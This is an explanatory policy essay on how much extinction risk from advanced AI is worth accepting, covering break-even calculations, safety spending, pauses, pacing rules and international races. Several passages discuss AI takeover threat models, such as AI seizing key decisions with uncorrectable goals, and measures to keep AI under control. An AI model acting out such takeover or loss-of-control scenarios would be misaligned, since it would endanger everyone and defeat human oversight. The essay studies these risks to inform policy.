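The basic idea needs only three quantities. Let V0 be people's welfare without the new AI, V1 their welfare if the AI goes well, and δ the chance that it kills everyone, which leaves a welfare of zero. Going ahead gives an expected welfare of (1 − δ)V1, so it pays when

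(1 − δ)V1 > V0, or δ < 1 − V0/V1.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the expected gains equal the expected loss.

Jones estimates V0 from the roughly $10 million that American agencies count as the benefit of preventing one death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what an average American consumes, so V0 is 6.

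V1 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number called risk aversion. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, welfare is:

- 6 + ln c with risk aversion of 1, known as logarithmic utility
- 7 − 1/c with risk aversion of 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2c²) with risk aversion of 3

All three utility functions equal 6 at today's consumption. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. However rich people become, welfare can never pass 7 under one of the other functions and 6.5 under the other.

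Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption tenfold. With risk aversion of 2, V1 is 7 − 0.1 = 6.9, and the break-even risk is 1 − 6/6.9, or 13 percent.

| Risk aversion | V1 if consumption rises tenfold | Break-even risk | Break-even risk if consumption becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 8.3 | 28% | Any risk below 100% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth barely changes the extinction risk worth accepting, because people who already live well gain little from more consumption and could lose everything. With logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify a 99 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes risk aversion above 1. Studies of how people save and work support that assumption, but they cover decisions about ordinary changes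 in income, and no one has observed people weighing a tenfold rise against a chance of extinction.

This calculation is a simplification. Everyone gets rich at once, incomes would otherwise stay flat forever, and AI either succeeds completely or kills everyone.

### Longer lives and future generations

Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI also doubles how long people live, V1 doubles from 6.9 to 13.8 and the break-even risk rises from 13 to about 57 percent. Doubling lifespans without making anyone richer would put it at 50 percent. The strongest argument for accepting risk is therefore that medical advances from AI could extend lives, but this is also the benefit with the least evidence behind it.

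Counting future generations can lower the break-even risk. Suppose the welfare of everyone not yet born is worth 600 on the same scale, a hundred times that of people alive today, and that our decision now affects it only if extinction occurs. V0 is then 606 and V1 is 606.9, so the break-even risk falls from 13 percent to about 0.15 percent. Even if AI doubled the lifespans of people alive today, the break-even risk would be only 1.3 percent.

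This result assumes that future people will be equally well off whether or not we go ahead now, for example because they can build safe AI later. If going ahead now were the only way to improve their lives, and improved them as much as ours, the 600 would become 690 and the break-even risk would return to 13 percent. Two people who care equally about future generations can therefore disagree about how much risk is acceptable because they disagree about this assumption.

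Jones found the same split by reducing how much the model discounts the future. With risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, the break-even risk fell from 7 to 3 percent if AI had no effect on death rates, but rose from 30 to 91 percent if AI halved them. It rose because every later generation would live longer and, in the model, only AI could provide those extra years.

Researchers also disagree about whether extinction is a special case. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, conclude that in standard population models, preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective. For instance, if population always grows at a fixed rate, a disaster that kills 1 percent of people also reduces the number born later by 1 percent. Concern for the future would then be a reason to prevent ordinary disasters as well as extinction.

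### Jones's own results

In the first of Jones's two models, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a constant hazard, which is the chance of a catastrophe in any year if none has happened yet. Society should keep using the AI as long as a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption than the growth rate divided by the hazard.

With a hazard of 1 percent, that ratio is 10, and the value of a year of life starts at 6. Under logarithmic utility, this value rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, which would increase consumption 55-fold but carry a one in three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk of extinction has reached 4 percent. If the hazard is 2 percent, the ratio is 5 and society should stop immediately, even under logarithmic utility.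 Forecasters cannot tell a hazard of 1 percent from one of 2 percent, so this model gives a government very little guidance.

In the second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people switch the AI on. The table gives the break-even risks.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
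| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, the values in the first two columns are well below the simplified figures of 13 and 8 percent. In Jones's model, consumption grows by 2 percent a year even without AI, so some of the wealth AI brings is wealth that people would have had later anyway.

Growth of 10 percent is also far more than economists expect. If AI raises growth from 2.5 to 3.5 percent, as in the survey's rapid scenario, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of about 1.2 percent with risk aversion of 2. Someone who doubts that AI will transform the economy should therefore demand more safety from it, unless they also think it is less dangerous. Jones suspects that an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous.

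### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Governments can also pay to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and estimates how much spending on safety would be worthwhile. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per capita.

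In the main case, AI brings a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For comparison, the United States lost about 4 percent of GDP by cutting economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent, though Jones does not argue that 4 percent was the right amount.

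The 15.8 percent counts only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size raises it to 29.5 percent.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. Justified spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs, and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

Those averages reflect the ranges Jones chose. The range for how well spending works is the least certain, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. Jones calculates that if money were a fifth as effective as in the main case, the right amount to spend would be roughly zero.

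A treasury could also reach opposite conclusions about spending from the same total risk, depending on when it expects that risk to occur. If the superforecasters' entire 0.38 percent risk of extinction from AI by 2100 fell in the next decade, Jones's formula would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year. Spread evenly over the century, the same risk would be about 0.05 percent per decade, below the 0.24 percent at which any spending becomes worthwhile in the main case. The formula would then justify no spending, which is too low because the model leaves out research that keeps protecting people in later decades.

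### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner reach a far lower break-even risk. By transformative AI they mean machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. They divide the path to catastrophe into four steps, each with its own probability: such AI arrives (p₁), it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), and its goals are either wrong from the start (p₃) or right at first but impossible to correct when they later go wrong (p₄). The chance of catastrophe is

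p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each probability is 50 percent, the total is 19 percent. Halving the chance of a takeover would halve the total. Halving the chance that the AI starts with the wrong goals would reduce the total only to 16 percent, because more systems would pass the first test and could then fail the second. Growiec and Prettner offer their probabilities only as illustrations, but the formula helps show which step a policy would affect.

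The preferred case assumes that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and that risk aversion is 1.5. Under these assumptions, a planner acting for everyone should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28 percent. This limit falls to about 0.001 percent if risk aversion is 2 and rises to 45 percent under logarithmic utility. If the yearly risk keeps climbing as people get richer, the planner in the preferred case should never go ahead with AI.

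The 0.28 percent figure is much lower than Jones's figures, even though the promised growth is three times as fast, and the main reason seems to be a choice of units. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum for survival, where they set welfare at zero. Their results fit their formulas only if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks more like an annual income in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. Consumption that high makes a year of life worth more than 400 times annual consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model.

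Jones puts American living standards at about 50 times those of the least developed countries. Using 50 instead of 47,000 in Growiec and Prettner's formula gives a break-even risk of about 9 percent. Their claim that AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends on an assumption that few people would accept if it were stated explicitly.

Their estimate of the value of safety is more robust. Under logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With the lower starting point, the figure would still be about 75 percent. But these figures are the most the planner would give up for complete safety, which nobody can provide, so they are not recommended levels of spending.

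### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the methods governments already use for road safety and pollution justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade at about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

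They propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate its value in four steps:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
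3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefits exceed the costs by more than 50%, even though Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures and counted only benefits to Americans. About $517 billion of the benefits would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think the package would actually lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would make it worth more than five times its cost.

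A critic can reply that the calculation is only as reliable as the 0.1-point estimate. Shulman and Thornley defend that estimate by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This is the kind of judgement about rare events that Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on.

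The reply is weaker for pandemics, because there is data on past ones. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, reducing the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost.

AI has no such record, but AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. By their method, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Even someone who doubts most estimates of AI risk might find a reduction that small plausible, though safety research that also made AI more capable could increase the danger. The argument supports research and testing much more clearly than it supports a ban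 on advanced AI, which could cost trillions in lost benefits.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out distant generations. They argue that a government that treated the loss of all future people as overwhelmingly bad would have to impose extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject this. One could reply that people can value future generations as much as present ones and still believe in limits on what a state can demand from citizens today. That moral position is reasonable, but a finance ministry can't use it to decide when to stop spending, as it can with cost-benefit analysis.

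### Who gains and who bears the risk?

The gains from AI might go to only a few people, whereas extinction would kill everyone. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) projects that if AI remains a tool that needs people, inequality will rise at first and later fall back. It also projects that once AI no longer needs human thinking, growth will speed up but people's share of income will shrink towards zero.

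Uneven gains lower the break-even risk. Suppose average consumption still rises tenfold, but nine people in ten get only 20 percent more and the remaining tenth gets the rest. With risk aversion of 2, the break-even risk for the majority is 2.7 percent. For society as a whole, it falls from 13 to 4 percent, because most of the gains go to people who benefit little from extra consumption. A credible plan to share the gains would therefore strengthen the case for going ahead.

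Jones points out that the poor have more reason to gamble than the rich. If consumption rose tenfold for everyone, a person who now consumes half the American average would accept a risk of up to 26 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept up to 6 percent. An average hides this disagreement, and better forecasts could not resolve it.

### Harms short of extinction and the loss of freedom

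AI could also leave people alive but permanently worse off. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a lasting outcome worth 3 on the welfare scale, half the value of life today. With risk aversion of 2 and a tenfold rise in consumption if all goes well, the break-even risk of extinction falls from 13 percent to about 7 percent. If the bad outcome were worse than death, with a value of −6, no extinction risk would be acceptable.

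Political freedom is harder to include in these calculations. If a small group used AI to take permanent control of a country and then made everyone rich, that future would score 6.9 in Jones's model, the same as complete success, because welfare in the model depends only on consumption and length of life. Growiec and Prettner count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as a catastrophe along with extinction, so a future in which people everywhere lived in comfort but had lost all control would score zero in their main calculations. Most people would probably put both futures somewhere in between, but the ability to remove a government has no market price, and surveys about road accidents don't measure how much people value it.

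### Consent

Governments expose people to risk whenever they build a road. Cost-benefit analysis is meant to reflect a kind of consent to this, because it bases the value of a life on risks that people choose for themselves. If workers want $1,000 a year to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, economists value a life at $10 million. But that value is based on small risks. By the same arithmetic, $1 million would compensate someone for a one in ten chance of dying, and many people would refuse that offer.

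Jones also acknowledges that, in the models, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person's risk is the same. Many people think the first is worse, and accounting for that view would lower the break-even risk.

The people who decide may not share the public's attitude to risk either. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the choice, and think their careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. Competition could push even cautious leaders to go ahead. A national vote would help, but voters in one country could not consent for people in other countries, who would face the same danger.

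Analysts can leave more of the decision to the public by not combining benefits and harms into one number. Gan, for example, reports the risk of catastrophe separately from the value of AI services to customers. Voters and ministers can then see how much of that value a safer policy would give up and decide whether the lower risk is worth it.

### Now, later or never

The break-even formula compares going ahead now with never going ahead. Governments can also wait, and Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk is still falling. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds pauses to the model, and a 2025 correction found that pausing was best under some assumptions.

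Suppose the risk today is 10 percent, people have 40 years left to live, and successful AI would raise consumption tenfold. With risk aversion of 2, the break-even risk is 13 percent, so going ahead is worthwhile under the formula. But waiting five years would be better still if it lowered the risk even slightly, to below 9.6 percent, because people would lose very little by spending five more years at today's living standards.

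If AI would also double the years people have left, they would lose much more by waiting. The same delay would then have to reduce the risk from 10 percent to about 3 percent to be worthwhile.

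## Should development be slowed to allow time for learning?

Delaying more capable AI postpones its benefits and may let a rival take the lead. Delay can still be worthwhile if people use the time to learn something that prevents a permanent mistake. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose a new AI system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and releasing it would bring gains of 100 if it is safe and losses of 500 if it is dangerous. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Now suppose a year of testing would show whether the system is safe, but the delay would reduce the gains to 95. The developer would then release the system only if it is safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 95 = 85.5.

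Waiting can be worthwhile even if the test is weak. If the test caught only one dangerous system in ten and never gave a false alarm, waiting would be worth 40.5, slightly more than releasing the system now.

But if nobody learned anything during the year, waiting would be worth only 35.5. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous system after losing 20 instead of 500, releasing now would be worth 88, more than waiting for a perfect test. The case for delay therefore depends on whether mistakes are permanent and whether people would learn anything just by waiting.

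### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI when people learn about its risks over time. It concludes that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. If damage may be irreversible, an industry that adopts early gives up the chance to decide later with better information.

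They also find that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly, even though faster improvement means larger gains. If the damage from misuse is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, the possible losses grow too, so it is worth learning more before relying on the technology.

Companies adopt AI too quickly when they do not bear all the damage they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a single rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough. A delay that makes sense for power grids, for example, may be far too long for translation services.

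Some harms appear only when many people use a technology, so a laboratory study can't show, for example, what ten years of using chatbots does to students' writing. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that when regulators learn from real-world use, a delay postpones the learning as well as the benefits, which generally favours faster adoption. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it. In a 2024 commentary, Gans therefore recommended changing institutions and infrastructure to make AI easier to remove. For example, a hospital could keep its staff trained to work without AI.

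Gans's argument applies only to harms that people can survive and correct, which excludes a permanent loss of control over AI because nobody could use the lesson afterwards. It also concerns using AI rather than training more capable systems, so a government could encourage schools and hospitals to use existing models while slowing the development of the next ones.

Limited trials are a compromise between waiting and full release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator decide whether to allow a system's immediate release or require a trial. If there is a trial, the regulator would use the results to approve or withdraw the system. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each believes.

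### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by use. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad, and cannot scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may bear less of the harm than society does or receive more of the gains.

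Their solution is an adaptive speed limit:

1. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows.
2. It makes that pace the maximum. The company can go slower but not faster.
3. It revises the maximum as new evidence arrives, whether from use or from the passage of time.

The regulator does not need to find out what the company knows. If the company goes as fast as the rule allows, development follows the path the regulator would have chosen. A company that goes slower, despite worrying less about harm than society does, has probably learned something alarming or wants to keep its options open, and society benefits from its caution.

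Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule gives a better worst-case guarantee than this one, whatever the company has learned and however little of the harm it bears. They also prove that this is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

The worst case in this proof covers the company's knowledge and motives, but not the probability that the technology is dangerous. To set the limit, the regulator still needs an estimate of that probability, which experts dispute for human-level AI. The model also has only one company, so no rival can overtake it. In practice, the regulator would have to choose something it could measure and limit, such as training compute or the number of users.

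### Bostrom's case for short delays

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

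Waiting may be better than launching now if safety research is reducing the risk of failure. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, but about one person in 40 dies during that year and misses the benefits. That loss is one-fortieth of 80 percent, or 2 percentage points, which is about equal to the gain. A more exact calculation gives 19 percent as the risk at which to stop waiting.

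The delays in this table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the launch thresholds follow from the same assumptions.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is at or below | Delay if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
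| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 50 percent, the delay is longest when safety progresses at a moderate rate. Waiting achieves little when progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast.

The best delay can change greatly if people care less about the distant future. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year. Discounting future years of life by 3 percent a year changes the best delay from zero to 29 years.

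Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the system they intend to release, and to slow down again after they have solved the easier problems. In one example, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year and 5 percent for five years after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years, whether the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent. Bostrom therefore suggests developing AGI quickly and pausing briefly before its full release.

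Better medicine would reduce the harm of waiting. If other advances had already cut death rates to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause in the same example would be 6.3 years with a starting risk of 50 percent.

Safety tests can justify either a longer or a shorter pause. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait by a year and a half and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because developers no longer delay systems that appear safe.

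### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Many people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and would refuse even a small risk of extinction in return for living to 1,000. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent.

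In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he considers the interests of existing people only one part of a broader moral view, but a part worth studying separately. He added that a patient can use a risk calculation and still make the final decision about surgery.

Another critic in that discussion argued that the same reasoning implies that earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. A defender replied that most people care mainly about those already alive, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked directly.

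The defender may be right about most people's priorities, but counting future generations can change the conclusion drastically, as it did in the earlier break-even calculations. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if future generations count fully, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. The 1,400-year life expectancy is also a guess about medicine that does not exist. A government should not use the 97 percent figure as a limit on acceptable risk. The calculation is more useful as a reminder that people die during a delay, so a pause should have a clear purpose.

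### How danger adds up over time

In Bostrom's main models, all the danger from AI comes at launch. If a catastrophe could happen at any time, it is more useful to model the risk per month or year, as Jones does.

A 1 percent monthly hazard of catastrophe gives a total risk of about 11 percent over a year, not 12, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe for all 12 months is 0.99^12, or about 89 percent. Over five years at the same hazard, the risk is about 45 percent. In general, if the hazards over a period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

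In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability and accumulates for as long as the model exists. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes.

Suppose having AI models carries a hazard of 0.5 percent a month, and each of ten advances adds 2 percent. If the advances take ten months, the hazards add up to 0.25, which is a 22 percent chance of catastrophe. If they take 20 months, the total is 0.30 and the chance is 26 percent. Slowing down increases the risk because people spend longer with dangerous models. But if the extra time lets researchers reduce every hazard by 30 percent, the total falls to 0.21 and the chance to 19 percent.

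### Proposals for pacing development

Gan analyses four options that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 for slowing the leading American companies:

- Companies stop improving their best models for a while and use all their compute to serve customers.
- Companies must spend a minimum share of their compute on customers and on safety research that they publish, for example 70 and 25 percent.
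- Companies may use only older models for AI research, for example those from nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and enforce a limit, for example a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

Dario Amodei also called for pacing in September, arguing that it could give researchers another year or two to work on safety.

The first three options fix how companies use their compute or models, so the government knows roughly how much delay to expect but not how much risk will remain. Under a limit on risk, the government knows roughly how much risk will remain but not how long the delay will be, because companies have to wait longer if safety research is less productive than expected.

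A government may want to limit the risk without delaying development so long that a rival takes the lead. Whether it can do so depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months at full speed. A rival would need another 12 months to catch up, so development can take at most 30 months. The limit on risk is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

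The calculation then has three steps:

1. Without any safety research, the hazard from having the final model would be 57 times the limit. Researchers would have to halve it almost six times.
2. If companies used all their compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17 months.
3. If safety research were half as productive, the same work would take more than 34 months, so no policy could keep both promises.

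The minimum productivity is 57 percent of what Gan assumes. Below that level, the government must accept more risk or more delay, unless someone finds a better approach to safety.

Gan also describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. For the first year, the company uses all its compute for safety research. By the end of that year, it has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original development path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half. It uses the rest for more safety research.

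At 69 percent productivity, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in Gan's main scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. They lose all of it over the first two years, because the company does not serve them again until month 30. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, a different policy would leave the same 8 percent risk, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent over five years.

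These numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements. The group supplied the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and the 12-month limit on delay. It also judged that strict safety rules could reduce the risk to about 40 percent, which Gan used to estimate how productive safety research is. Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a 25 percent chance of AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. Lowering the danger and the limit on risk in proportion would change the 8 and 75 percent figures but not the 57 and 69 percent thresholds.

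A monthly limit also protects less than it seems to, because risk accumulates over time. If the hazard stayed exactly at Gan's limit for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The policy described above has a much lower chance of catastrophe only because the hazard stays below the limit for most of that time. A government that wants to control the total risk should limit it directly.

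If safety research achieved nothing, some of the pacing options would raise the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, the minimum compute shares would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, and a long enough lag on research models would raise it by 16.8 points.

### When to pause

Bostrom would pause after AGI exists, but in Gan's main scenario it is better to pause as soon as AI has automated software engineering. Pausing then for 12 months and moving the research compute to safety reduces the risk from 75 to 15 percent.

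Gan assumes that lessons from weaker models protect people equally well from stronger ones. If half of that knowledge were lost by the end of the takeoff, and the strongest models made safety research three times as productive, the best time to pause would be the tenth month. Pausing then would reduce the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. In Gan's main scenario, a pause after about month 17 increases the risk, because the existing model is already very dangerous and little development remains that could benefit from new safety knowledge.

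Computing power may also keep growing during a pause. When development resumes, companies can move through the remaining stages faster, so they spend less time with each dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, this makes an early pause useful even if nobody learns anything from it. But Gan assumes that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. If sudden advances are harder to control, the unused computing power could make the period after the pause more dangerous.

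A pause can fail for political reasons too. Bostrom warns that if governments pause too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move AI development into secret military projects, and a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban.

### What a rival changes

A leading country that pauses alone has limited time before a rival overtakes it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country with a six-month lead and estimates this time at about 12 months, mostly because it assumes from the start that the rival needs 12 months to catch up.

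*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to race or pause. Pausing makes a country's AI completely safe. If a country races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. Winning safely is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe is a multiple of that value.

Suppose the countries are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. With fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, racing against a country that has paused raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The formulas then give these choices:

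| Cost of catastrophe | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | Race | Both race |
| 3 | Pause | Race | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

When the cost is 1, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is rational for each even though both would be better off if they both paused. Each can expect 0.5 if both pause, but only 0.275 if both race.

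When the cost is 3, each country wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, so inspections could be enough to get both to pause. When the cost is above about 9, each country is better off pausing whatever the other does.

Sharing the benefits also makes a pause easier. If the loser received half the value of winning, a mutual pause would be stable once the cost was above 0.3. If the loser received nothing, the cost would have to be above 1.6. A country that is far behind is harder to persuade. If it had only a 10 percent chance of winning under a mutual pause, and the loser received nothing, it would agree to pause only if the cost were above about 3.7.

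Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing opinion polls, international summits and new safety institutes. These are weak evidence that any government values safety above winning. One of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, lasted only until January 2025. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

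The model's most generous assumption is that pausing removes all the risk. If safety research is unproductive, as Gan considers possible, countries gain less from a pause and have less reason to agree to one. The model also includes only one decision, so it cannot show what happens if a country promises to pause and then cheats.

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* tries to solve the problem with an international deal, because the group does not expect the leading company to have much of a lead or to slow down alone. Companies would have to publish their research, so each government could see what the others were doing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, narrowing the gap between countries makes a mutual pause more attractive to the one that is behind. But in an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, knowing more about a rival's progress led competitors to take fewer safety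 precautions. The openness that supports the deal could therefore make a race more dangerous if the deal collapsed.

### Evidence for going faster or slower

| Question | Evidence for slowing down | Evidence for going faster |
|---|---|---|
| Does time make AI safer? | Safety methods developed on one model still work on stronger ones | Useful safety research requires models that do not exist yet |
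| How do people discover harms? | Laboratory tests reveal them before release | They appear only after many people use AI |
| Can people undo mistakes? | Essential services can no longer run without AI | Operators can switch AI off and continue working |
| What do people lose by waiting? | Existing AI already provides most of the medical benefits | Important treatments depend on more capable AI |
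| What will rivals do? | Inspectors can detect secret development | Less careful rivals continue in secret |

Governments could test whether safety methods still work on stronger models by asking developers to apply each method, unchanged, to the next model. If a method prevents 90 percent of dangerous actions in one model and 85 percent in the next, methods developed during an early pause could provide lasting protection. If it prevents only 30 percent in the next, researchers may need to save most of the pause for later models.

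## Which measures are worth taking whatever the timeline?

Some measures help whether human-level AI arrives in 2028 or 2050, and a government can start on them before deciding whether to slow development. Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much their value depends on when human-level AI arrives. They consider four investments useful in every future: technical experts in government, an independent ability to evaluate AI, systems for tracking its progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. These would keep their value even if a new design replaced today's AI, because none of them depends on one kind of model.

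Other policies are worthwhile only on a particular timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if powerful AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it is far away. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state which timeline such a policy assumes, so that they know when to reconsider it.

They also think governments should continuously support AI research, training and computing infrastructure, whatever the forecasts. This is more debatable, because public money for computing power could make dangerous systems arrive sooner.

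### Six policies

The same test gives the following results for six policies.

| Policy | If human-level AI arrives before 2030 | If it arrives after 2040 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts who test AI models | Ministers hear about dangerous abilities early | Experts check the AI used in hospitals, banks and weapons | Useful either way |
| Stronger cyber defences for hospitals and power grids | AI-run attacks do less damage | Ordinary criminals do less damage | Useful either way |
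| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | A novice with AI's help has more trouble making a virus | So does anyone else | Useful either way |
| Compulsory licences for the most capable models | Officials may stop a dangerous release | Companies and customers bear years of delay for little extra safety | Pays if AI comes soon |
| Waiting for job losses before reforming support for workers | Help arrives too late | Help goes where the losses are | Pays if AI comes late |
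| Export controls on AI chips | A rival stays behind at the critical time | The rival may have built its own chip industry | May reverse |

The three measures that are useful whatever the timeline cost little by government standards. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) proposes at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government body that evaluates AI models, and $80 million a year for a system to look for new diseases in travellers, wastewater and hospital samples. That system would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a virus, since natural epidemics will continue.

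Building systems to support workers is useful on any timeline. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining capacity and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. A government can still wait for evidence of job losses before it pays out more money through these systems.

### Export controls on chips

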